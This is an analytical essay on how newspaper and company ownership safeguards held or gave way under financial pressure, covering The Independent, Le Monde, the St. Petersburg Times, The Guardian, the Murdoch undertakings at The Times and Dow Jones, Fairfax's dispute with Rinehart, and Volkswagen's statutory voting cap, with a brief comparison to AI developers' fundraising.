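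Three journalists from the Daily Telegraph launched The Independent on 7 October 1986 as a national newspaper without a press baron. Whittam Smith wrote in *A newspaper is no ordinary business, it is a trophy asset* that he and his co-founders raised £18 million from about 30 pension funds, unit trusts and insurers, and limited the size of each holding to prevent a takeover. He recalled in The Independent in 2016 that the paper told readers in its first issue that no investor held more than 10%. The formal limit may have been somewhat higher.

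The limit did not stop Robert Maxwell, who owned the Daily Mirror and was the kind of owner the founders feared, from acquiring 5% before the launch. The Spectator's *Maxwell's house* (1986) traced the stake to a fund management company where one manager's sister was married to a son of Maxwell's. But 5% gave Maxwell little power, and after his death the administrators of his businesses sold a holding of 2.3%.

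Fear of Maxwell may have hurt the paper more than his shareholding did. Andrew Brown, who joined the paper before its launch, wrote in *Sir Andreas Whittam Smith was an ambitious editor* (2025) that Whittam Smith spent £20 million on a Sunday edition in 1990 to stop Maxwell from buying the company. The media scholar Julian Petley says instead, in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2016), that the company was responding to a new rival, the Sunday Correspondent. If Brown is right, the founders did not trust their own ownership limit. They had reason to doubt it, because shareholders could vote to remove it and financial institutions had little reason to refuse a generous bid.

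The Sunday paper appeared just before a recession. The company cut its costs, but its competitors did not, which Whittam Smith attributed to their owners' willingness to pay for prestige. The Independent began losing money and needed capital. Its investors had no political ambitions, which had suited the founders, but this also meant the investors cared only about profits and dividends. Some declined to invest more.

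An ownership cap makes this problem worse. Suppose ten investors each own 10 of a company's 100 shares, the most a 10% cap allows, and the company needs to sell 50 new shares. If only one of them is willing to buy, that investor would end up with 60 of 150 shares, or 40%. The cap forbids this, so the company has to change the cap or find new investors.

### How the limit gave way

The founders sought investment from newspaper publishers that were not rivals, because these could bring expertise as well as money and seemed unlikely to interfere. According to The Independent's *'Independent' board supports consortium bid*, the publishers of Spain's El País and Italy's La Repubblica led a rescue in November 1990. *Board to consider funding options* (Lister, 1993) reported that each held 18% by May 1993. If the original limit was anywhere near 10%, the company had lifted it by then.

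Reports from 1993 and 1994, and Whittam Smith's own account from 1998, show that the new shareholders came in before Rupert Murdoch cut the price of The Times in 1993. In 2016 Whittam Smith misremembered the order, writing that the dispersed ownership had lasted until the price cut. An ordinary recession was therefore enough to end the original arrangement, before any rival had started a price war.

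The founders lost control of The Independent because of the price war. In September 1993 The Times cut its price from 45p to 30p. The Independent raised its own price to 50p, and between October and December its readership fell from 329,000 to 302,000. Petley estimates that the first nine months of the price war cost Murdoch's company about £45 million, two and a half times the capital that had launched The Independent. The Office of Fair Trading, the British competition regulator, took no action.

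In January 1994 Whittam Smith joined the Spanish and Italian publishers and Mirror Group, the owner of the Daily Mirror, in a bid for the company that published The Independent. He argued that, with Maxwell dead, Mirror Group belonged to institutions and had no tycoon in charge. Maggie Brown (1994), in *Mirror group to join in consortium bid for 'Independent'*, quoted him as saying that the papers were "desperately short of money". The Independent's journalists voted to reject the bid, saying that Mirror Group's chief executive, David Montgomery, had broken written guarantees to his own staff within days of taking the job.

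The consortium's formal offer, on 4 February, valued the company at about £55 million, or £2.61 a share. Wilkinson and Counsell (1994) reported in *O'Reilly buys 24.99% stake* that within hours Tony O'Reilly, who controlled an Irish newspaper group, bought 24.99% from the institutions at £3.50 a share. These investors had backed a paper with no dominant owner, but sold a quarter of it to one buyer in a day. The consortium then raised its cash offer to £3.55 a share, and the board accepted. The Moscow Times' *Consortium Buys British Newspaper* described the choice as "selling out or going bust".

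The new money brought a change of control. The European Commission found in *Case No IV/M.423* (1994) that no one had controlled the company before the bid. Afterwards the three publishers could appoint six of the seven directors. The Spanish and Italian groups had agreed to vote together on the board, and Mirror Group could propose the budget and send disputes over it to an independent expert.

The paper's need for cash weakened the British government's safeguards as well as the company's own. The government could have imposed a new limit, and a House of Commons motion signed by 109 members, *Newspaper Publishing Plc Purchase*, asked the trade minister, Michael Heseltine, to stop any shareholder from buying beyond 30% without his permission. Heseltine consented to the bid on 18 March 1994 without a competition inquiry because he judged that the papers were "not economic as going concerns",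 according to Hansard (1994), the parliamentary record. He attached no conditions and thought guarantees of editorial independence unnecessary.

| Date | Main holders of The Independent's parent company |
|---|---|
| October 1986 | More than 30 institutions, none above 10% |
| May 1993 | Publishers of El País and La Repubblica, 18% each |
| February 1994 | The same two, 18.6% each; O'Reilly's group, 24.99%; three founders, 10% |
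| 1995 refinancing | Mirror Group and O'Reilly's group, 43% each; publisher of El País, 12% |
| April 1996 rights issue | Mirror Group and O'Reilly's group, 46.4% each; publisher of El País, 6.7% |
| March 1998 | O'Reilly's group, 100% |
| April 2010 | Alexander Lebedev's holding company, through a subsidiary that bought the papers |

The later rounds show how capital needs squeeze out smaller owners. *Big shareholders back pounds 23m Newspaper Publishing cash call* (Grimond, 1996) reports that when the company raised £23 million in 1996, the publisher of El País declined to contribute and its share shrank. In 1998 Mirror Group sold out, apparently because the investment was hurting its own share price, and O'Reilly's group bought the rest, which Whittam Smith called the end of the experiment.

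By 2010 The Independent's losses had reached £301 million. O'Reilly's group sold the daily and Sunday titles to the Russian businessman Alexander Lebedev and his son Evgeny for £1. According to the CCPC's *M 10 008 Lebedev Independent Determination* (2010), a ruling by Ireland's competition regulator, the seller paid the buyer to take the titles and said they would otherwise close. Petley puts the payment at £9.25 million. The print editions ended in March 2016. When a Saudi investor bought 30% of the online business in 2017, Press Gazette reported that the editor had told staff a formal shareholder agreement, the paper's first, would protect its independence.

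Whittam Smith said that none of these owners ever tried to influence coverage. He was not a neutral witness, since he had recruited several of them and was writing in a paper they owned, though he had no obvious need to repeat the claim in 2016. Brown thought the change of ownership ended the paper's independence and original character "entirely". Both may be right if a paper can lose its character through cuts and new management without an owner ever dictating an article. A limit on shareholdings does little to prevent that kind of decline because it doesn't provide money for journalists.

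### Le Monde: staff with a veto and no money

Le Monde's journalists started from a stronger position, because they owned a large part of their newspaper. Hubert Beuve-Méry founded it in Paris in 1944. After he nearly lost his post in a dispute in 1951, the journalists formed a society that received 28% of the company, enough to block changes to its statutes. Their stake rose to 40% in 1968 and later fell, but the journalists and other staff groups together kept control. A candidate to run the newspaper needed the votes of 60% of the journalists' society. In 2007 the society refused another term to Jean-Marie Colombani, who had led the group for more than a decade.

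These rights gave the staff power over who ran the company but no means of financing it. The group had borrowed to expand while print sales and advertising weakened. In 2005 it brought in outside shareholders, including Prisa, the Spanish publisher that had also invested in The Independent. By 2010 it owed more than €100 million and urgently needed a buyer.

The staff could still choose the buyer. Three businessmen jointly offered about €110 million: Pierre Bergé, a co-founder of the Yves Saint Laurent fashion house; Xavier Niel, who had made his fortune in telecoms; and the banker Matthieu Pigasse. A rival group included the telecoms company Orange and the owner of the magazine Le Nouvel Observateur. The three businessmen won about 90% of the journalists' votes and took a majority stake in the company that November.

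Le Monde's journalists kept their vote on who would edit the paper. Staff, readers and other small shareholders pooled their shares in the Pôle d'indépendance (independence group), which held enough to block major changes. The new owners also signed a charter that barred them from interfering in editorial decisions. These terms were better than those The Independent's founders obtained in 1994, probably because Le Monde's staff had a vote on the sale and two bidders to choose from. The Independent also had two bidders, but the institutions held the deciding shares and had no reason to bargain for editorial rights.

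Bergé died in 2017, leaving Niel and Pigasse in charge. The remaining gap became visible in October 2018, when Daniel Křetínský, a Czech billionaire with large coal and gas businesses, bought 49% of the holding company that owned Pigasse's stake. Křetínský bought no shares in Le Monde itself, so the staff had no say. The same route may remain open at The Economist, through a takeover of Exor.

The journalists asked for the right to approve any new controlling shareholder. The dispute intensified in 2019, when Pigasse and Křetínský negotiated to buy Prisa's remaining stake, which would have strengthened them against Niel. That September, hundreds of Le Monde's journalists published an appeal. Niel signed the agreement first, and Pigasse followed within weeks under considerable public pressure.

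The agreement lets the Pôle d'indépendance refuse a new controlling owner, whereas a cap would have limited every shareholder to a set percentage. Křetínský kept his minority interest after the agreement, until Niel's company agreed to buy him out in 2023. The agreement came nine years after the rescue, when no new crisis was forcing the owners to accept it. The staff had leverage because a public fight with a newspaper's own journalists damages its owners.

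Niel voluntarily went further, announcing in 2021 that he would transfer his shares to a non-profit fund for press independence. He completed the transfer in 2024, after he had become the dominant shareholder. This kind of fund, an independence trust, removes the risk that an heir will sell the shares or inherit control, but someone could still capture the fund's board. The transfer also depended on Niel being rich enough to give the shares away, which a company cannot guarantee in its charter.

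### The St. Petersburg Times: buying out a hostile shareholder

Nelson Poynter, who owned the St. Petersburg Times, wanted to keep it from being sold to a newspaper chain after his death. In 1975 he founded a non-profit school for journalists, now called the Poynter Institute, and when he died in 1978 he left the school a majority of the company's voting shares. A buyer could not outvote the school, even by acquiring all the other shares.

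Poynter's relatives held about 40% of the company's voting stock and had caused little trouble. In 1988 his nieces sold that stake to Robert Bass, a Texas investor, for about $28 million. Bass's group could not gain a majority unless the school sold its shares, so it campaigned against the company's management and for a better return on its money.

In 1990 the company bought Bass's shares for about $56 million, roughly twice what he had paid two years earlier. That was a lot for a single newspaper to spend to end the dispute, but the paper was profitable and could afford it.

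The school would have kept its majority in the St. Petersburg Times without the settlement. By paying for one, the company ended the dispute and removed the risk that a court or a tired board might eventually give Bass more. The weak point in Poynter's plan was the relatives' freedom to sell their shares. A clause giving the company the first right to buy those shares, or requiring the school's consent to a sale as The Economist's articles require the trustees', might have prevented the fight with Bass.

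The gift to the school also left open another route to single-person control. For decades the newspaper's chief executive also chaired the school's board, and outgoing leaders picked their successors. This kept outsiders away but gave great power to whoever held the job, so it depended on each leader not abusing that power.

The paper, renamed the Tampa Bay Times in 2012, later ran short of money as print advertising collapsed. In 2017 it borrowed from a group of wealthy local people that included its own chief executive. Borrowing did not dilute the school's votes, but it made the school dependent on lenders, who can set conditions and seize assets after a default.

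### Who had money in reserve

The Guardian is the usual example of a newspaper with money to support its independence. In 1936 John Scott, whose family owned the paper, gave the family's shares to a trust to protect the paper from inheritance taxes and from sale. The Scott Trust had legal control from the start but no large endowment. In 1966, when the paper was losing money, the company's chairman proposed a merger with The Times, and the editor and the trust's chairman had to fight to prevent it.

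The Manchester Evening News subsidised the Guardian for years, and the group later owned a large share of Auto Trader, a marketplace for used cars. Selling the remaining stake in 2014 raised about £600 million and left the trust with a fund that has since been worth more than £1 billion. The Guardian can now lose money in most years without asking anyone for capital.

| Newspaper | What guarded its independence | Money when the test came | Result |
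|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | A limit on each shareholding | Little cash, and investors unwilling to add more | One owner within twelve years of launch |
| Le Monde | Staff control and a vote on who ran the paper | Heavy debts | Loss of control, with vetoes kept and later extended |
| St. Petersburg Times | A school with most of the votes | A profitable business able to pay for a buy-out | Control kept, at a cost of about $56 million |
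| The Guardian | A trust owning the whole company | Profits from other businesses, then an endowment | Control kept |

### Does a cap last only while a company can do without a large investor?

The Independent supports this claim most directly. Its founders had spread the shares as widely as they could, but the limit lasted only until the paper first seriously needed capital. Whittam Smith himself stated the rule as "no profits, no independence". The limit's defenders invited the new investors in, so nobody had to defeat it in court or outvote them.

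A company can give up its independence even when it has enough money. Reuters could pay its bills in 2007, but its trustees still waived the ownership cap because they thought the company would do better under a large owner.

A need for capital does not always end in single-person control. From 1990 to 1998 The Independent had several large owners, and none of them controlled it alone. The founders' ownership limit could have risen to 20% or 25%, and control would still have required a group of investors. But each refinancing left fewer owners willing to pay, and no one had the power to insist on a new limit while one would still have helped. A clause that raises a cap in fixed steps, and lets a class of shareholders or a trust refuse the next step, would at least force a negotiation over each increase.

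A voting cap works better than an ownership cap in a cash crisis because it does not limit how much money an investor can put in. Exor accepted a 20% voting cap at The Economist, but The Economist was profitable. An investor asked to rescue a failing company will usually want to replace its managers, and it cannot do that with 20% of the votes. Choosing a voting cap over an ownership cap therefore helps most before a crisis, when the company can still turn investors away.

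Investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights when they badly want the shares. The Independent's institutional investors accepted a limit in 1986, when the paper was a promising start-up, but by early 1994 the company had to accept directors chosen by its rescuers. AI developers are more exposed to the same pressure because they raise far more outside capital than any newspaper.

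## The Times, Dow Jones and Fairfax: promises asked of a powerful buyer

The Independent could not bargain because it needed money at once, but a seller with several possible buyers can ask for promises before handing over control. Rupert Murdoch made such promises when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times in 1981, and again when he bought The Wall Street Journal in 2007. Both times an editor left under pressure soon afterwards, and the people responsible for protecting editors did not stop it. By contrast, the Australian newspaper company Fairfax Media kept a large shareholder off its board in 2012. Gina Rinehart, a mining billionaire, had bought almost a fifth of the company, and the directors told her she could join the board only if she accepted their rules on editorial independence. She refused and never got a seat.

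### What Murdoch promised in 1981

The Thomson Organisation said in October 1980 that it would close The Times and The Sunday Times the following March unless it found a buyer. *Media Policy*, a chapter in the report of Britain's Leveson Inquiry into the press, explains that union disputes had stopped publication for 11 months in 1978 and 1979, and that by September 1980 Thomson had lent the papers £69.8 million without interest. Seven bidders came forward. One offered more money than Rupert Murdoch but would not commit to keeping the papers going.

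Murdoch already owned The Sun and the News of the World. On 21 January 1981 he appeared before a committee made up of the papers' chairman, their two editors and three of their independent national directors, outsiders who sat on the board to protect the papers' independence. He accepted its terms, which Times Newspapers Holdings' *The Future of Times Newspapers* (1981) made public the next day:

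- The board could appoint or remove an editor only if a majority of the national directors agreed.
- The same majority had to agree to any future sale of a title.
- Neither the owner nor the management could instruct the editors on the selection and balance of news and opinion.
- The editors would appoint their own journalists, within an annual budget set by the board.
- The national directors would have to approve new members of their group.

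The sale also needed the consent of John Biffen, the trade secretary, who normally had to wait for a report from the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. The law let him consent without one if each paper was uneconomic and the case was urgent, and Thomson's deadline made it urgent. Biffen told Murdoch on 26 January that he favoured an investigation, but the commission could not promise a report in under eight weeks, and Biffen consented the next day.

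Biffen turned the promises into eight legal conditions. The ones on editorial independence went into the companies' articles of association, and changing those provisions required a minister's consent. Anyone knowingly involved in a breach faced up to two years in prison, a threat that the trustees of Reuters and The Economist never had behind them.

Parliament debated the sale the same day, and Hansard's *Times Newspapers* records several objections to the guardians. John Smith, for the opposition, said a special class of shareholders, which he thought was the Astor family, had the right to nominate some of the national directors. Under the new terms the owner would appoint them. He also complained that the directors, who had previously helped to choose the editor, would now have only a veto. Jo Grimond, a trustee of The Guardian, doubted that a veto was worth much, because it is hard to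 reject a respectable candidate who is merely not the best. Smith's motion lost by 281 votes to 239.

### Harold Evans's year at The Times

Harold Evans, who had edited The Sunday Times since 1967, became editor of The Times in 1981. In the Leveson Inquiry's *Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012), he testified that Murdoch was a good owner for about six months and then broke all his guarantees. Evans said he never received the annual budget that his control of staffing depended on. He also said Murdoch called in Evans's journalists without telling him and objected to articles that were gloomy about the economy.

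The national directors did act on one of Evans's complaints, reversing a transfer of the two titles to another Murdoch company. The board had made the transfer at a meeting that only two of its nine directors attended, and neither editor was there. A transfer of ownership is recorded and can be undone, but it is much harder to judge when months of phone calls and arguments over dinner become interference.

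Evans's editorship ended in March 1982. According to an account quoted in the London Review of Books' *Cross Words*, the deputy editor and the managing editor tried to resign, but Murdoch turned them down and asked for Evans's resignation instead. Evans resisted for several days, then resigned. Murdoch asked the national directors to approve the deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, as Evans's successor. The directors could have blocked a dismissal, but because Evans had resigned, they could only decide who replaced him.

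Two weeks later an MP called it a constructive dismissal, meaning that Evans had been forced to resign. Biffen replied that no condition had been broken and that Evans could have taken his case to the national directors but "chose not to" (Hansard, 1982). When Jonathan Aitken, from Biffen's own party, asked why there was no proper mechanism for calling on the directors, Biffen said there was one.

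Biffen was right that Evans had a remedy, but it was unattractive. Evans would have had to persuade a majority of the directors to side with him against the owner and his own senior colleagues, and if he had won, he would still have been working for Murdoch.

Murdoch denies that he broke his word. In the Leveson Inquiry's *Morning Hearing on 25 April 2012* (2012), he testified that he had never instructed an editor of The Times or The Sunday Times. He said the home editor, Fred Emery, had warned him of a staff "insurrection" against Evans, and that Evans was the only Times editor he had asked to leave. Evans had written that Murdoch told Emery the undertakings were not worth the paper they were written on. Murdoch denied saying or thinking this. By Murdoch's account, Evans once offered to write whatever Murdoch wanted, and Murdoch replied that this was not his job and asked only for consistency.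 He readily acknowledged deciding major political questions at The Sun, such as which party to support.

Evans ridiculed the story about his offer, but he was not impartial about Murdoch. The inquiry heard that he had called Murdoch "evil incarnate" in early 1982. The two attempted resignations support Murdoch's claim of a staff revolt, but they don't settle whether he also interfered, and an owner can have both good and bad reasons for removing an editor. In 1983 a later trade secretary, Norman Tebbit, told Parliament that "so far as I am aware" Murdoch's company had complied. He had no regular way of knowing, because nobody had to report to him.

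### How the undertakings ended

In January 2019 Murdoch's British company, News UK, asked the government to let the two papers share journalists. The culture department, DCMS, agreed the market had changed but found the protections weak. Its *Notice of Consultation on the Proposed Undertakings Given by News Corp UK* (2019) lists the gaps. The national directors did not have to be independent of News UK and could serve indefinitely. They had no duty to meet the editors, no clear way to hear complaints and no procedure for enforcing the undertakings or reporting a breach. Aitken had raised much the same problem 37 years earlier.

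The new version, which the government accepted that July, limited the national directors to nine years, barred members of the Murdoch family from the role and required annual reports to the minister. It also let the minister release the company from all its commitments if the company asked in writing and circumstances had changed materially. News UK made that request in February 2021, about eighteen months later.

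DCMS's *Notice of Consultation on the Secretary of State's minded decision* summarises the advice the minister received. The competition regulator found that keeping the papers separate prevented real savings, but that the independence obligations made up only a small part of the papers' costs. Ofcom, the media regulator, thought releasing the company from these rules would give the owner more opportunity to influence the papers, though on balance it did not expect harm to the public interest. The minister could have ended the separation requirement and kept the independence obligations, but she released the company from both in February 2022.

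The independent national directors, who were the guardians of the undertakings, did not object to ending them. Grabiner, Hill and colleagues wrote on the directors' behalf in *Letters from Editors and INDs* that the undertakings were "no longer relevant" and that the editors' contracts were a better place for assurances. Tobitt (2022) reported in *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end* that 17 directors, including all the independent ones, resigned from the papers' holding company the following month, leaving two News UK executives. The company proposed a committee of at least three people to mediate disputes about independence. But only the editor can enforce a promise in an editor's contract, and the editor can give it up in return for a pay-off.

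### Dow Jones: a family that could say no

Dow Jones, which published The Wall Street Journal, seemed much harder to buy. The Bancroft family owned about a quarter of the company but held about 64% of the votes, mostly through super-voting shares with ten votes each. No bidder could win without the family's support, so for decades nobody seriously tried.

In spring 2007 Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share, about $5 billion in total, for Dow Jones, whose shares were trading at about $36. Family members with just over half of the company's votes at first opposed the bid. But those votes were spread among dozens of relatives and their trusts, and many of the relatives had no connection with the paper except its dividends, which had been disappointing. The Reuters merger, announced two weeks after Murdoch's bid became public, also made Dow Jones look small beside its competitors.

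The family's 64% of the votes protected it less than it appeared to. Other shareholders held about 36% and had every reason to take a 65% premium. If they all did, relatives with little more than 14% of the votes, less than a quarter of the family's block, could complete a majority. By the end of July, family members with about 37% of the votes had agreed to sell. A buyer can't win control by dividing a family when one founder holds the super-voting shares alone, as at some technology companies.

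Murdoch had offered the family a board like the one at The Times. This led to a five-member special committee on editorial integrity, which the family made a condition of the sale. The committee could veto the hiring and firing of the Journal's top editors, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Its members included former heads of the Associated Press and Tribune Publishing. Each received $100,000 a year, Fox Business reported in *Dow Jones panel concerned about hacking scandal*.

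News Corporation took over Dow Jones in December 2007. On 22 April 2008 Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's managing editor, resigned, and the committee found out only after the matter had been settled. Talking Biz News (2008) cited a report that Robert Thomson, the Journal's publisher, and Les Hinton, the chief executive of Dow Jones, had told Brauchli earlier that month that they wanted to choose their own editor. A media law professor quoted in the report questioned whether he had left voluntarily. The agreement had the same loophole as in the Evans case, although it was negotiated with the same buyer 26 years later.

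In a chronology that Talking Biz News excerpted, the committee protested that learning of the resignation afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". It could still veto Brauchli's successor, so it could have refused to approve anyone until it had established why he left. Instead it accepted Thomson, a former editor of The Times, as an "excellent choice". WARC, a marketing news service, reported that Hinton apologised and that the committee called the process "unacceptable" but concluded that editorial integrity had played no part in the departure. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed* (2008) argued that the committee's powers were broader than its conduct suggested.

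The committee did not speak publicly again for three years, according to Poynter (2011). It did so in July 2011, when Hinton resigned over phone hacking at Murdoch's British newspapers, which he had previously run. The committee called the hacking "deeply concerning" but found no evidence of wrongdoing at the Journal or Dow Jones, according to Insurance Journal's *Panel Says No Evidence of Wrongdoing at Dow Jones* (2011). That finding counts in Murdoch's favour, but it does not settle whether he had changed the paper.

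### Fairfax: no signature, no seat

Fairfax published The Sydney Morning Herald, The Age and the Australian Financial Review. Its charter of editorial independence was a statement of principles, not part of the company's founding document. Reuters' *Fairfax denies top shareholder Rinehart board seats* reported that by June 2012 Rinehart had built an 18.7% stake and wanted up to three board seats. She had bought her shares from other investors, so Fairfax had received none of her money and owed her nothing in return.

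The board's suspicion was reasonable. The Conversation's *MPs warn Rinehart against editorial meddling at Fairfax* reported that Rinehart had hinted she wanted the power to hire and fire editors. Politicians from both main parties spoke against her. Many observers believed she wanted a platform for her views on mining and carbon taxes.

On 27 June the board refused to appoint Rinehart unless she accepted the editorial charter "as it stands", along with governance principles under which editors, not the board, decided on stories. She had threatened to sell her shares if she did not get a board seat, according to Mumbrella's *Fairfax board holds out against Rinehart despite share dumping threat* (2012). Two days later, after she insisted that the dispute was not about editorial control, Fairfax Media's *Statement* (2012) said that it was, and that she also wanted control of the company without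 "paying a premium". Australian law generally requires anyone who wants to go above 20% of a listed company to make a takeover offer to the other shareholders, usually at more than the market price.

According to radioinfo, an executive at Rinehart's mining company responded that Fairfax had broken its own charter in the past and that even with two seats her company could not make Fairfax sustainable. Fairfax was shrinking and had just announced large job cuts, so a large shareholder had good reason to want changes. GXpress' *No seats for Rinehart* (2012) reported that the sitting directors had not signed the charter. If so, the board was asking more of her than of its own members, which weakens its claim to be applying a neutral rule. But the rule placed little burden on someone who did not want to direct coverage.

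Fairfax held to its refusal, and Rinehart never joined the board. She cut her stake to just under 15% within weeks and sold the rest in February 2015 for about A$306 million. Her Fairfax stake might otherwise have won her a seat, since she got one at the television network Ten with a smaller stake of a little over 10%.

### Why the refusal worked

| | The Times | Dow Jones | Fairfax |
|---|---|---|---|
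| Investor's stake when the clause was tested | 100% | 100% | 18.7% |
| Who could enforce it | The editor, by appealing to the national directors; the government, by prosecuting | The special committee | The board |
| Who appointed or paid the guardians | Murdoch's company appointed them, with the existing directors' approval | Murdoch's company paid them | The shareholders as a whole elected the directors, and the company paid them |
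| Remedy | A veto, a ruling on disputes, or prison | A veto and public criticism | Not appointing her |
| What happened if nobody acted | The editor was gone | The editor was gone | Rinehart stayed out |

The last row explains most of the difference. Fairfax's directors only had to keep declining to appoint Rinehart. They did not have to prove that she had done anything wrong, go to court or reverse a decision. The guardians at The Times and the Journal had to confront an owner who had already acted, on behalf of an editor who had already left. Few people would do that for an editor whose colleagues had turned against him, as at The Times, or who had agreed to go, as at the Journal.

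The severity of the remedy mattered much less. The promises at The Times carried the harshest penalty of the three, but nobody ever used it. A minister would need extraordinary evidence to prosecute a newspaper owner over a missing budget or a bullying conversation, and would have to be willing to antagonize the owner's newspapers. A modest remedy that takes effect automatically, such as the suspension of votes above Reuters' ownership cap, is more credible.

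One limit of the Fairfax condition is that it could keep out people who refused to sign, but not people who signed and later changed their minds. Murdoch, according to Smith, had accepted the 1981 terms "without demand, qualification or query". If Rinehart had done the same, she would have joined the board, and Fairfax would have depended on her keeping her promise, as The Times had depended on Murdoch keeping his.

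It also worked only because Rinehart was a minority shareholder. With a majority of the shares, she could have replaced both the directors and their charter. Even with a minority stake, she could have tried to overturn the board's refusal, though she never did. Australian law lets any holder of 5% of the votes call a shareholders' meeting and propose directors. If 60% of the shares had been voted, her 18.7% would have been about 31% of the votes cast, and she would have needed the holders of another 11.3% of the company to win.

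The sellers of The Times and Dow Jones had the same kind of power over Murdoch until they sold, and they used it to get promises about how he would behave. They could instead have asked for a special share held by outsiders, like the one Reuters created three years after the Times sale. It would have let the guardians choose their successors and sue without depending on the owner or a minister. The Astor shareholders' right to nominate directors was a small version of this, and Thomson and the government did not preserve it.

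Better drafting would also have helped. Both agreements protected editors from dismissal, but Evans and Brauchli resigned. If the agreements had required the guardians' consent for any change of editor, whatever the reason, both editors would have stayed in post until someone had asked them in private whether they wanted to leave. The guardians would also have had the advantage that Fairfax's directors had, because the owner would have had to wait for their decision.

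Fairfax's independence charter eventually became the weaker kind of promise. In 2018 Fairfax's directors recommended a merger with Nine, a television company, which acquired all of Fairfax's shares and said it would keep the charter.

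## Volkswagen and Air Canada: caps written into law

The Independent's investors could give up their ownership limit because it belonged to them, but only the legislature can change a limit set by statute. Germany and Canada both passed such laws when they privatised Volkswagen and Air Canada. Canada's cap blocked a hostile bid for Air Canada in 1999. Germany's cap on votes at Volkswagen lasted until the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against it in 2007. Within fifteen months, the carmaker Porsche owned most of Volkswagen's voting shares.

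### The settlement of 1960

In the 1950s the federal government, the state of Lower Saxony, Volkswagen's workers and the trade unions all claimed to own the company. The workers and unions dropped their claim in 1959 in return for protection against a single dominant shareholder. Germany gave this account in the case that ended the cap, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (European Court of Justice, 2007). According to Schmid and Buhr, the federal and state governments each kept 20% of the shares, and the proceeds from selling the rest went to a charitable foundation.

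A law of July 1960 set out the protections:

- No shareholder could cast more votes than 20% of the share capital carried, and nobody could get around this by voting other people's shares as a proxy.
- Decisions that normally need three-quarters of the capital represented at a meeting, such as changing the articles or merging, needed more than four-fifths.
- The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, which hires and dismisses the managers, for as long as they owned any shares at all.

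The cap was originally 0.01%, and the two governments were exempt. Each government had as many votes as 2,000 shareholders at the limit. In 1970 Germany raised the cap to 20% and applied it to everyone.

Lower Saxony's 20% was enough to block any decision for which the law required more than four-fifths of the vote, because the other shareholders together held exactly 80%. The Bundestag's *VW-Gesetz* (2004), a briefing by the German parliament's researchers, attributes this veto to the voting cap, but the majority rule produces it without any cap. The cap mattered for ordinary decisions, including the election of board members. If a buyer owned 75% of the shares and Lower Saxony 20%, the cap would leave each with 20 of the 45 votes cast at a full meeting, and the small shareholders would decide the result.

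### Porsche buys more shares than it can vote

In March 2005 the European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Germany to court over the Volkswagen law. That autumn Porsche, which the Porsche and Piëch families controlled, became Volkswagen's largest shareholder. DW's *Porsche Becomes VW's Major Shareholder* (2005) put Porsche's stake at 18.53%, just under the cap.

By October 2007 Porsche had nearly 31% of Volkswagen, according to the Khaleej Times. The cap kept it from voting about a third of those shares, so it was probably counting on the court to remove the cap. According to Just Auto's *VW law violates EU rules*, Porsche's chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, had reportedly said that so few shareholders attended German annual meetings that the largest could control Volkswagen with less than half of the shares.

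On 23 October 2007, the court rejected Germany's argument that the law only restated a private agreement among the people who had claimed the company. It held that an agreement becomes a state measure once it is in a statute, because its parties can no longer change it without parliament. The judges accepted that voting caps are a common tool of company law, but distinguished a cap that shareholders may choose from one that the law imposes. Volkswagen's shareholders could not have chosen one, because Germany had banned voting caps in listed companies in 1998.

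The European Court of Justice objected to the combination of the cap and the four-fifths majority because it gave the two governments more influence than their investment would normally give them, which could deter investors from other EU countries (*The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital*, 2007). The court, which had already ruled against several governments' golden shares, also rejected the reserved board seats.

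Germany defended the law by citing the 1959 promise to protect workers and small shareholders from a dominant owner. The court said Germany had not shown why this protection required governments to have a permanent privileged position, and noted that workers already had their own board members. It also thought a government might use its position for public purposes that hurt the company and its other shareholders. The workers had given up their claim to own Volkswagen in return for a clause, but they could not defend that clause in court because Germany was the only defendant.

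Germany responded by repealing the cap and the reserved seats but keeping the four-fifths majority. This response began with a government bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Überführung der Anteilsrechte* (2008).

### The options and the price spike

| Date | Porsche's share of Volkswagen's votes |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | 18.53% |
| October 2007 | Nearly 31%, of which the cap let it use 20% |
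| 16 September 2008 | 35.14% |
| 26 October 2008 | 42.6%, plus options on 31.5% |
| 5 January 2009 | 50.76% |
| 31 December 2025 | 53.3% |

*Porsche increases its VW Stake to 35.14 per cent* (2008), a statement from Porsche SE, the families' holding company, said the stake ensured "a lasting majority" at Volkswagen's annual meetings. If Lower Saxony voted its 20% against Porsche, this would be true only when no more than about a third of the remaining shares voted.

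Porsche had also bought cash-settled options, which pay the holder the difference between the market price and an agreed price but deliver no shares. Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) disclosed on 26 October that these covered another 31.5% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares, for a total of 74.1%. Banks that sell such options usually buy the shares to protect themselves. Lower Saxony held about 20%, so only about 6% of the shares were likely to be for sale.

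Many investors had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. They now had to find shares to return. The price briefly passed €1,000, according to Porsche SE's *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008). At that price, Volkswagen's ordinary shares were worth about €295 billion. Porsche said it had made the disclosure to give these investors time to close their positions. It now offered to settle some of its options to calm the market. In 2016 a German court acquitted Wiedeking and his finance director, Holger Härter, of market manipulation.

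On paper, the options earned Porsche €6.83 billion in the 2007–08 financial year and €6.84 billion in the following six months, according to *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options*. But VW's higher share price also made the shares Porsche still needed more expensive. Porsche's car sales fell by 18% between August and November 2008, and Härter said the company was "not ready to buy VW shares at ridiculous prices", DW reported.

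### Which rule stopped Porsche

Porsche aimed to reach 75% in 2009 and then sign a domination agreement, a contract that lets a parent company give binding orders to a subsidiary's managers. The agreement would also have let Porsche use Volkswagen's cash to help repay the money it had borrowed to buy the shares.

German law requires three-quarters of the capital represented at the meeting to approve such an agreement, so 75% would have been enough at any other listed company. At Volkswagen, it would have fallen short of the required four-fifths even if only Porsche and Lower Saxony had voted, because Porsche would have had 75 of 95 votes, or 78.9%. The four-fifths requirement therefore blocked the domination agreement, but it did not stop Porsche from acquiring a simple majority. The voting cap would have done so if it had still been in force.

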